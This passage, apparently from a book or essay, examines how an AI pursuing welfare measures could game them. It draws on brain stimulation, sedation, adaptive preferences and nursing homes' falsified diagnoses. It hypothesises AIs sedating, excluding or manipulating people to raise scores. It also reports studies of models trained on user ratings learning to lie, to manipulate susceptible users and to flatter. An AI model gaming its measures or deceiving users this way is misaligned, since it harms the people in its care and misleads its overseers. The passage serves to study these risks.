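Doctors now treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric illnesses with deep brain stimulation, in which a battery under the skin powers permanent electrodes. Schlaepfer (2008) stimulated the nucleus accumbens of people with severe depression and found no liking effects. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. But soon after it came on, one man remarked that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and would like to, and he went the day after his operation. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years.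 Both look like clear cases of wanting, and the wanting was apparently pleasant.

A German man of 33 responded very differently to electrodes in the same structure, implanted to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. He smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales.

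This is better evidence than anything from Heath, because the man described the pleasure in his own words and his ratings changed with the voltage. At 4 volts he would have met at least three of the four measures of welfare: he reported being happy, he apparently felt pleasure and he had no anxiety. But the test was short, and nobody knows what he would have said after a month. The jump in anxiety also shows that an AI couldn't just turn the voltage all the way up. It would have to find each person's best setting and perhaps keep adjusting it.

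The next day, the man asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that moods should be free to rise and fall and that good events should be able to feel good. The man soon stopped coming to his check-ups. In a 2012 article, Synofzik and two colleagues found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier, but they objected to the risks, the expense, and the lack of evidence that it would benefit anyone.

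An AI that aimed to satisfy preferences would presumably have agreed to his request. Whether it should have agreed depends partly on whether the stimulation had influenced the request. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, warn that stimulation can directly influence patients' later choices about their treatment. They think its reversibility can strengthen patients' autonomy, because what a patient chooses with the stimulation on can be compared with what they choose with it off. A custodian AI could make the same comparison, but if it cared only about getting the answer it wanted, it would ask with the stimulation on.

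Stimulation for Parkinson's disease also changes mood, sometimes unintentionally, and an elevated mood doesn't necessarily stay pleasant. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe a 73-year-old man whose elevated mood was linked to stronger activation of one part of the target region. In an older case, a woman acted as though she were in love with two neurologists when her electrode was switched on. She later went on shopping binges, but as the stimulation continued she became tense and hostile, and believed her sons were plotting to take her money.

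Some doctors use stimulation to relieve misery instead of adding pleasure. In 2003, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a woman with depression that nothing else had helped. Nine volts at the electrode's lowest contact had no effect, but at 6 volts on the next contact, half a millimetre higher, she suddenly felt a great calm. It vanished as soon as they switched the current off. Mayberg says that she brings patients from "minus 10 to 0", and that what they do from there is up to them. One patient, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did. A later controlled trial of stimulation at the same target found no clear advantage over sham treatment after six months, so even this relief is uncertain.

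### Opioids and stimulants

Drugs would be easier to give to billions of people than electrodes. Opioids such as heroin and morphine are the obvious candidates because they act on the same kind of receptor that, when activated in the hotspots, increases liking. But the brain responds less with repeated use, so people need larger doses for the same effect. Tolerance to the dangerous slowing of breathing tends to develop more slowly than tolerance to the pleasure, so taking enough to feel the original high becomes riskier.

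People can take opioids for years without raising the dose. Many former heroin users take methadone this way, as a prescribed replacement. But a steady dose mainly serves to prevent withdrawal and let them feel normal. That might be enough for an AI that measured only distress, but not for one that measured pleasure. It also resembles Parfit's imagined drug, since users have a strong desire each day that the next dose satisfies.

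Stimulants such as cocaine may be even less suitable. Berridge argues that repeated use can make the brain more sensitive to cues for the drug, so that people want it more but enjoy it less. It also seems that no single chemical controls how good life feels. In *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reviewed human experiments and found that the two chemicals play different parts in how people process reward and punishment.

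### What sedation removes

Sedatives reduce distress most reliably when they make a person unconscious. An unconscious person isn't in pain or afraid, so deep sedation gets the best possible score on a measure of distress. But it gives no pleasure, and an unconscious person can't say whether they are satisfied.

An AI's incentive to use deep sedation therefore depends on how it treats missing answers. If it scores them as zero, deep sedation is one of its worst options. If it leaves them out of the average, it has a reason to sedate the unhappiest people. Suppose eight people rate their lives at 8 and two at 3, for an average of 7. Sedating those two raises the average to 8 without improving anyone's life. A rule to reduce average distress similarly gives an AI a reason to kill the most distressed people first.

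An AI that needs people awake enough to answer questions could sedate them lightly, as some care homes have done to keep residents calm. But people become tolerant to common sedatives such as benzodiazepines, and the drugs can leave them confused or unsteady. No existing sedative is known to keep a healthy person calm, awake and satisfied for decades.

Outward signs of distress are a poor guide to what a sedated person feels. Intensive-care staff can't ask deeply sedated patients about pain, so they look at their faces, their arm movements and whether they fight the ventilator. A drug that paralyses the muscles would remove all three signs without relieving the pain. During surgery, anaesthetists often combine such drugs with others that cause unconsciousness, and occasionally the others fail to keep the patient unconscious. A large British and Irish audit published in 2014 estimated that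 patients reported having been awake after about one in 8,000 general anaesthetics with a paralysing drug, compared with one in 136,000 without. Some had been terrified and unable to signal. An AI that had learned to recognise distress only from faces and movements would have detected none in these patients.

### A woman with almost no pain or anxiety

The best evidence that contentment can last comes from a woman whose contentment came from neither drugs nor brain stimulation. In 2019, Abdella Habib, James Cox and colleagues described a Scottish woman who, in her sixties, needed almost no pain relief after a normally very painful hand operation. She had often cut or burned herself without feeling it. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she didn't panic even in emergencies. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family.

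She lacks part of FAAH-OUT, a stretch of DNA near a gene called FAAH, and also carries a common variant that weakens FAAH itself. The FAAH enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood has unusually high levels of anandamide and related substances. In rats, anandamide injected into the accumbens hotspot increases liking for sweet tastes, so her chemistry plausibly affects her mood as well as her sense of pain.

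Her case shows that a person can go for decades with very little distress and still hold down a job, love people and answer questions. Tolerance evidently didn't cancel the effect, which counts against the view that the brain must always return to an average mood. But she is only one person, and scoring zero for anxiety isn't the same as feeling constant pleasure. She also wasn't living in bad circumstances, so her case can't show that she would have stayed content if an AI had taken away her work and her family. Her condition has also led to unnoticed injuries and memory lapses.

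Copying her chemistry in adults has proved difficult. A drug that blocked the FAAH enzyme raised anandamide in people with knee arthritis, but relieved their pain no better than a placebo. Perhaps the change has to be present from birth, or other effects of her mutation also matter. An AI willing to wait a generation could alter embryos instead, which might greatly reduce its need for electrodes.

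The table compares these cases with the four measures that a custodian AI might use.

| Case | Reported satisfaction | Felt pleasure | Absence of distress | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-19's septal electrode | Heath reports good feelings, not satisfaction with life | Disputed | Unclear | Yes, judging by his presses |
| Thalamic electrode | Unlikely in later years | Some, mixed with anxiety | No | She wanted both more and less |
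| Accumbens electrode at 4 volts | Yes, during a short test | Yes, during a short test | Yes, during a short test | He later asked for more current |
| Long-term opioids | Varies | Mostly fades | Partly, while the supply lasts | The craving, but often little else |
| Deep sedation | No answer | No | Yes, if truly unconscious | No |
| FAAH-OUT mutation | Probably | No sign of constant bliss | Very nearly | Depends on her life, as for anyone |

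### Limits of today's methods and limits that might last

Electrodes and drugs are unreliable largely because they act on more of the brain than intended. An electrode stimulates every kind of cell around it, and in Mayberg's operation a half-millimetre difference in placement determined whether it worked. Swallowed drugs spread through the whole brain, including places where they reduce liking or slow breathing. Researchers can already be more precise in rats. They have made particular cells sensitive to light, then doubled the rats' liking for sugar by flashing light at one hotspot. A superintelligent AI could presumably do this in people, without the operations and battery changes that make present implants expensive.

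Tolerance may be a similar problem. It comes from changes in cells, and an AI that understood those changes could try to prevent them. The case of the woman with the FAAH-OUT mutation suggests that lasting calm is biologically possible. Lasting ecstasy may be possible too, but that is a guess, because there is no comparable case of it in someone who otherwise functions well.

Other limits concern how feelings work. In one set of experiments, the same drug in the same part of a rat's accumbens could produce eating in a quiet, familiar room and fear under bright lights and loud music. If people's brains work similarly, an AI would have to consider people's surroundings when choosing a treatment, although it would control those too. A mood that never responds to events would also make people worse at looking after themselves, but this would matter little to an AI willing to do everything for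 them. Pleasure may not require sound judgement. Berridge and Kringelbach note that people who had lobotomies, which disconnected or destroyed much of the front of the brain, could apparently still enjoy food and sex.

No technology can make an unconscious person feel pleasure or sincerely report being satisfied. An AI that cares about pleasure or such reports will therefore have to keep people conscious, and only one that cares about distress alone can make them permanently unconscious.

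People can want something without liking it, and better technology won't necessarily solve the problem this raises. Suppose an AI learned what happiness is from eager behaviour, such as people coming back for more and protesting when someone takes something away. With more precise control of the brain, it could produce that behaviour more strongly and fill the world with people who, like the woman with the thalamic electrode, can't stop stimulating their brains and no longer enjoy it. Even a hedonist, who might welcome a population in real and lasting bliss, would regard that as a disaster.

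## How far reported satisfaction can part from a good life

A custodian AI may not need drugs or electrodes to raise a satisfaction score, because people often come to terms with poor circumstances on their own. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster uses the fable to argue against the view that people are well off when they get what they want. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone else eats the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he could never have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to give them to someone else.

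An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Elster argues that if preferences adapted without limit, people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did to them. In that case, a custodian AI that measured welfare by satisfied preferences could get a perfect score by waiting for people to adapt.

In his 1985 lectures, *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who has been made satisfied with their lot by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that their happiness is worth something, but he can't believe that they are doing well. The philosopher Hugh Breakey points out that Elster objects to preferences formed this way because they are not autonomous, while Sen and Martha Nussbaum object because they lead people away from things that are objectively good. A hermit who deliberately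 trains himself to want little might satisfy Elster, since he chose his wants, but Sen could still think he was missing a great deal.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of the preferences people form by adjusting to what they can get are fully rational and worth pursuing, even though other philosophers dismiss them as sour grapes. For example, someone too short for professional basketball who comes to love coaching has made a sensible adjustment, partly because nobody could have made her taller. But a custodian AI would decide what was within people's reach, so it could take something away and then be credited with their satisfaction once they stopped missing it.

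Sen also observes that a person can value something and still have learned to be happy without it. This suggests that an AI would do better to ask people which life they prefer than how satisfied they are. Suppose a woman would rate a free life at 7 and a confined life at 5, and a drug that lifts her mood raises both ratings by 3. Confined and drugged, she reports 8, which looks like an improvement on 7. But if the AI asks which life she prefers, she still chooses freedom, which she would now rate at 10, so the AI can detect her loss unless confinement has changed her preference too.

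### Locked-in patients who call themselves happy

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues asked members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the illness). Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 47 (72%) gave a score of zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median score was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

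The researchers had invited 168 people, of whom 91 (54%) replied, and 26 of those left out answers that the analysis needed. The share of all those invited who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. The true share is probably below the 72% found among those analyzed, because patients who replied but skipped these questions were in more pain, and the most miserable patients may not have replied.

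The answers themselves may also be unreliable. Patients needed a carer's help to complete the questionnaire, and it must be hard to tell the person who feeds you, by blinking, that you are miserable. The researchers asked helpers in writing not to influence the answers. About half of the patients who called themselves happy did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes their happiness harder to interpret. Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, but that could be because unhappy patients die sooner.

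The other reading is that outsiders are wrong about these lives. Most of the patients (82%) were comfortable with their personal relationships, and only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a separate study that followed 39 patients for six years. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their level of disability at the start did not predict how they rated their lives at the end. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, cite earlier findings that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume.

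The second reading seems closer to the truth, even if 72% is too high. A list theorist can explain much of this happiness without calling it a mistake. The patients had lost almost all movement, but most lived at home and had a partner who cared about them.

A single satisfaction score still leaves out important parts of a person's life. Only 21% of Bruno and colleagues' patients spent most of the day on activities they considered important. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients had pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff. A custodian AI that relied on complaints to detect distress would have recorded most of the patients in pain as free of it.

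Reported satisfaction can also understate how good a person's life is. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes between how people judge their lives overall and how their lives feel from moment to moment. A patient who reports low overall satisfaction may still have mostly pleasant days.

### When the number changes and the feeling does not

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* points out that getting used to something can involve a change in values, emotions, behaviour or standards of judgement. If only the standards change, a person can report more satisfaction without feeling any better.

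*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) examines whether a whole country's reported satisfaction can fail to track how good its people's lives are. Between 1959 and 2008, American income per head almost tripled, but average life satisfaction showed no clear trend on a scale from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. One explanation is the hedonic treadmill, in which people expect more as their lives improve and so feel no better. The other is rescaling, in which people do feel better, but their idea of the best possible life also improves, so they give the same feeling a lower number.

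Let *c* stand for a person's circumstances and *a* for their aspirations. On the treadmill view, the satisfaction they feel is *h*(*c*, *a*), so aspirations affect the feeling itself. On the rescaling view, it is *h*(*c*), and aspirations affect only the number the person chooses to report. Prati and Senik write that number as (*h* − *k*)/*d*, where *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has moved and *d* is how much the scale has stretched.

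A custodian AI could exploit this by shrinking the scale. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is 6, and the AI controls what she learns about other lives until the best life she can imagine is one she would once have rated 7. On the rescaling view, *k* is then zero and *d* is 0.7, so she reports 6/0.7, or about 8.6, although she feels exactly as she did before. If the treadmill view is right instead, her lower aspirations would make her feel better, and a hedonist could approve.

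To estimate how much rescaling occurs, Prati and Senik compared how people rated their lives at the time with how they later rated the same period. Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959, but in 1964 they rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92. An experiment in which people recalled their answers after two weeks suggested that faulty memory explains only about 0.12 points of such a gap. If rescaling explains the rest, American satisfaction at least roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008. Prati and Senik consider this as implausible as no change at all and expect the truth to lie in between.

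The Ukrainian figures are more relevant to life under a custodian AI. Ukrainians gave their lives the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After the correction for rescaling, their satisfaction had fallen by about two points. If the correction is right, the ordinary measure missed nearly all of the decline in satisfaction during the war.

The correction could be wrong because, as Prati and Senik acknowledge, the treadmill and rescaling views predict the same answers. In a British panel of 990 people, changes in two versions of the corrected measure correlated more strongly (0.53 and 0.60) with people's own sense of whether their lives had got better or worse than changes in ordinary scores did (0.34). But the corrected measure relies on the same memories of the previous year that people used to judge whether life had improved, which explains some of the agreement.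 More direct evidence of rescaling comes from an American survey in which 42% of people said that their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower.

Feelings do not adapt to everything. Prati and Senik point out that accident victims in a 1978 study reported being significantly less happy than other people did. Writers nevertheless often cite the study as showing that accident victims soon recover their former happiness.

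Scores also depend on whom people compare themselves with. Severely ill patients often judge their lives against those of other patients, so Bruno and colleagues asked their patients to compare against their own past instead. A custodian AI could raise scores by letting people meet only those who were worse off. People who depended on the AI for everything might also be reluctant to tell it that they were dissatisfied with its care.

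Asking people to rate both their past and their present could expose an AI that had shrunk the scale they use to judge their lives, since they will probably use the same scale for both. But Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, found in surveys of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France that people tend to understate their past happiness and overstate how much their lives have improved. People might therefore tell an AI that life was better than it used to be, even if the AI had done nothing to improve it.

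### Nursing homes that sedated residents

American nursing homes show how human caretakers behave when a measure affects their reputation. Antipsychotic drugs treat disorders such as schizophrenia, but they can also sedate people, and regulators warn that they may increase the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. Federal rules forbid homes to use them for the convenience of staff. *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), describes homes that broke this rule.

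One home gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies". Another gave one to a woman who shouted at night, although her family said this happened when staff were slow to answer her call light. A third woman disliked the shower nozzle and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup, but they gave her the drug and left the cup out of her care plan.

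Some staff were frank about their reasons. A director of nursing said medication was the fastest and easiest approach. A psychiatrist said one man would do fine without his monthly injections, but the home didn't have the staff to deal with his behaviour. In Louisiana, nurses gave an 88-year-old a second dose nearly every night to "keep it smooth sailing", although there was no record of disruptive behaviour.

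The staff did all this to keep residents quiet, not to make them report more satisfaction. The woman with the dolls was apparently quite satisfied already. Quiet would have counted as a success under a measure based on outward signs of distress.

To discourage unnecessary antipsychotic use, the federal government bases its star rating for every nursing home partly on the percentage of residents taking the drugs. The percentage leaves out residents with schizophrenia, who may well need them, so a home could improve its rating by diagnosing more residents with schizophrenia. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) found that homes did this. At one, the reported rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnosis to residents' records. At another, a nurse practitioner added it for dozens of residents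 in a single day. Company officials told staff at two homes to use it for anyone on antipsychotics who had one of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma. Staff at several homes also altered assessments they had already submitted and blamed data-entry errors. The false diagnoses did further harm, because staff sometimes attributed infections to schizophrenia before anyone had properly assessed the resident. Some families did not know about the diagnosis.

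Both reports used the same 40 inspections, which date from 2018 to 2021, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. The inspector general selected them deliberately rather than at random. HealthDay's *Nursing Homes Accused of False Diagnoses to Hide Drug Use* quotes another trade association as saying that they do not indicate national trends, which is a fair objection to any claim about how common the practice is. An earlier federal report found that more than one in five residents received antipsychotics in 2019, but some of them will have needed the drugs. The 40 inspections still show how easily custodians can change a measure when they supply the data for it.

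In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began using a new version of the measure. Its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that the new version adds insurance claims to the homes' own reports and checks schizophrenia diagnoses against those claims. This raised the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. The increase includes drug use that homes had failed to report as well as residents they had wrongly excluded, so it isn't an estimate of false diagnoses. In its October update, CMS corrected the new version by removing some hospice patients it had counted by mistake, about 2% of the residents in the measure, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* (2026).

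Better data won't help if nursing homes switch to drugs that the measure doesn't count. *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, a critique by the consultancy Manatt, argues that the measure may have led homes to substitute other psychiatric drugs and opioids. If so, the homes did what Yudkowsky expects an AI to do when its programmers forbid one plan, which is to switch to the plan it ranks next.

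### Patients who like their doctors

Satisfaction scores could be misleading even when nobody falsifies them. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied 51,946 American adults who had rated their health care overall and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them time. It compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, illness and previous use of care. The most satisfied spent 8.8% more on health care the following year. They also had a 26% higher risk of dying, based on 36,428 of the adults, whose deaths were tracked for an average of 3.9 years. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm.

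Another explanation is that seriously ill people rely on their doctors more and so appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues had some evidence against this, since the most satisfied patients rated their own health as better, and the extra risk of death rose to 44% when the researchers left out the sickest people. But *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015) describes a reanalysis of the same data that supports this explanation. Only 21% of the deaths in the reanalysis, about 270, had causes that medical care could have prevented. For those deaths, the extra risk among the most satisfied patients was 23%, which could easily be due to chance. For deaths that care could not have prevented, it was 26% and statistically significant. Extra attention to people who were already dying explains that pattern more naturally than unnecessary treatment does. Patients who were among the most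 satisfied in two successive years had no significant extra risk.

So satisfaction probably doesn't increase patients' risk of dying, but neither analysis suggests that it helps them live longer. An AI trying to help people live long, healthy lives would learn little by asking whether they liked their doctors.

In 2014, patient surveys made up 30% of hospitals' score in a Medicare payment programme, according to Hays. At the time, the surveys asked how well staff had controlled patients' pain. Critics said this encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids, and from 2018 Medicare no longer used the pain questions to set payments. Some studies found that patients who took more opioids were more satisfied with their care, but studies in emergency departments found that an opioid prescription made little difference to patients' ratings. Even a clear link between opioids and satisfaction would not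 show that doctors prescribed the drugs to improve their scores.

### How an AI's position would differ

Nursing-home staff often sedated residents because they were short of time. A custodian AI would have time to answer every call light immediately and pour every bath from a cup. If its only goal were to keep residents calm, these methods might work as well as a drug, and the most common excuse for sedation in the inspectors' reports would no longer apply. But the Louisiana nurses drugged someone who was already calm because that person might not stay calm. An AI trying to make a good score as certain as possible would have the same reason to sedate calm residents.

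An AI would also face none of the outsiders who exposed the homes. Inspectors could enter the buildings, interview staff and read the records. A psychiatrist who had known one resident for years could say he did not have schizophrenia. Some employees objected to the false diagnoses, although their companies overruled them. Even with this scrutiny, it took until 2026 to correct a measure that the inspector general had questioned in 2021. A custodian AI might produce all the records itself, and there might be no employees to object.

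An AI that nobody could punish would have no need to deceive inspectors. It would falsify a diagnosis only if that improved the score it was pursuing, for example by excluding unhappy people from an average.

The evidence about adaptation applies more directly to a custodian AI, because it concerns the people receiving care rather than those providing it. People in the AI's care would still get used to losses, adjust their idea of a good life and hesitate to complain. What the AI did with these tendencies would depend on its goal. The nursing homes are a poor guide to this because they acted for money, ratings and convenience, and gained little from residents' satisfaction. An AI that cared about satisfaction, even as a crude score, would probably have let the woman keep her dolls and not given her the drug.

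## What AI systems trained on user approval do

AI developers have more to gain from satisfied users than nursing homes have from satisfied residents, and some train their models partly on users' approval. Current AI systems are therefore a closer test of what pursuing approval leads to. The best-documented behavior associated with it is sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. In one set of experiments, training on approval also produced lies and manipulation.

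### A small model trained on simulated ratings

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are free to the developer and track whether people like the product, so developers may be tempted to train on them directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well almost all the time. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

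| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage the desire and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had gone through, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
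| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one more than three times as large.

The simulated users were designed to reward harm, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to provide it. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. In a more informative experiment, they made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and encouraged their harmful desires while giving everyone else sensible advice.

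An example with invented numbers shows why training can favour targeting such a small group. Suppose honest advice pleases 90% of ordinary users and 60% of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 20% of ordinary users and 95% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs up 89.4% of the time, one that encourages everyone gets 21.5%, and one that encourages only the susceptible users gets 90.1%. The gain over being honest with everyone is less than a percentage point, but training still favours it, and a developer who looked at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

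Two attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But as with other patches, blocking one way to get a high score led the model to another. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

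The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this is a reason not to rely on an AI's own account of why it treats people as it does.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects the model's memory of past conversations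 made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, so the ratings probably contributed, but they have not been shown to be the only cause.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they couldn't quantify the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

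In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people come to regret being flattered. But an AI that looks further ahead can also gain more by changing what people want, as the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o picked out susceptible users or lied to get better ratings. The episode confirms that real ratings can push a widely used model towards pleasing people, but it doesn't show that they produce everything Williams and colleagues found with simulated ratings.

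### What people approve of in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

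According to Anthropic's summary of the research, only about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude told users they had conclusive evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others it called someone's partner toxic, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

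Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The classification, done by another Claude model, is also rough. The reported check is that more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which isn't very demanding on a four-level scale.

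The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values or judgement. One person said of a message that Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

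Training on user approval seems to correct for harms that people notice, as long as they give their ratings after the harms have become clear. It does not correct for false beliefs, because people who still hold them don't know that anything is wrong. An AI trained on delayed ratings might therefore learn not to write messages that users regret, but still learn to confirm their theories about the world. Such training would discourage the curated illusion less than the other three routes to a high score.

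The evidence for this is only a correlation. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more honest answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the models, the users or the habit of giving feedback had changed.

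Developers rarely train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, and often use a reward model to score answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts chosen to invite bad ones. Picking the answers it scored highest, from as many as 32 per prompt, didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. That is better than the users' ratings alone would suggest, but selecting answers with this reward model still did little to protect people.

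### Flattery, quarrels and friends

Before testing how sycophancy affects what people think and do, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Some disagreement with the forum is to be expected, but not in half of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of actions that involved such things as deception, self-harm or breaking the law.

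Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

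People also preferred the version that did this to them. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

One weakness is that the study compared flattery only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more contrite, and not from flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approving.

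In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and they followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

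That difference is small, and the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Their standard of comparison seems to have changed. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Those who felt almost as well understood by the chatbot were less satisfied with human company. Satisfaction scores depend on comparisons, as the evidence on adaptation showed, and here the comparison with the chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with friends and relatives who were presumably no worse than before.

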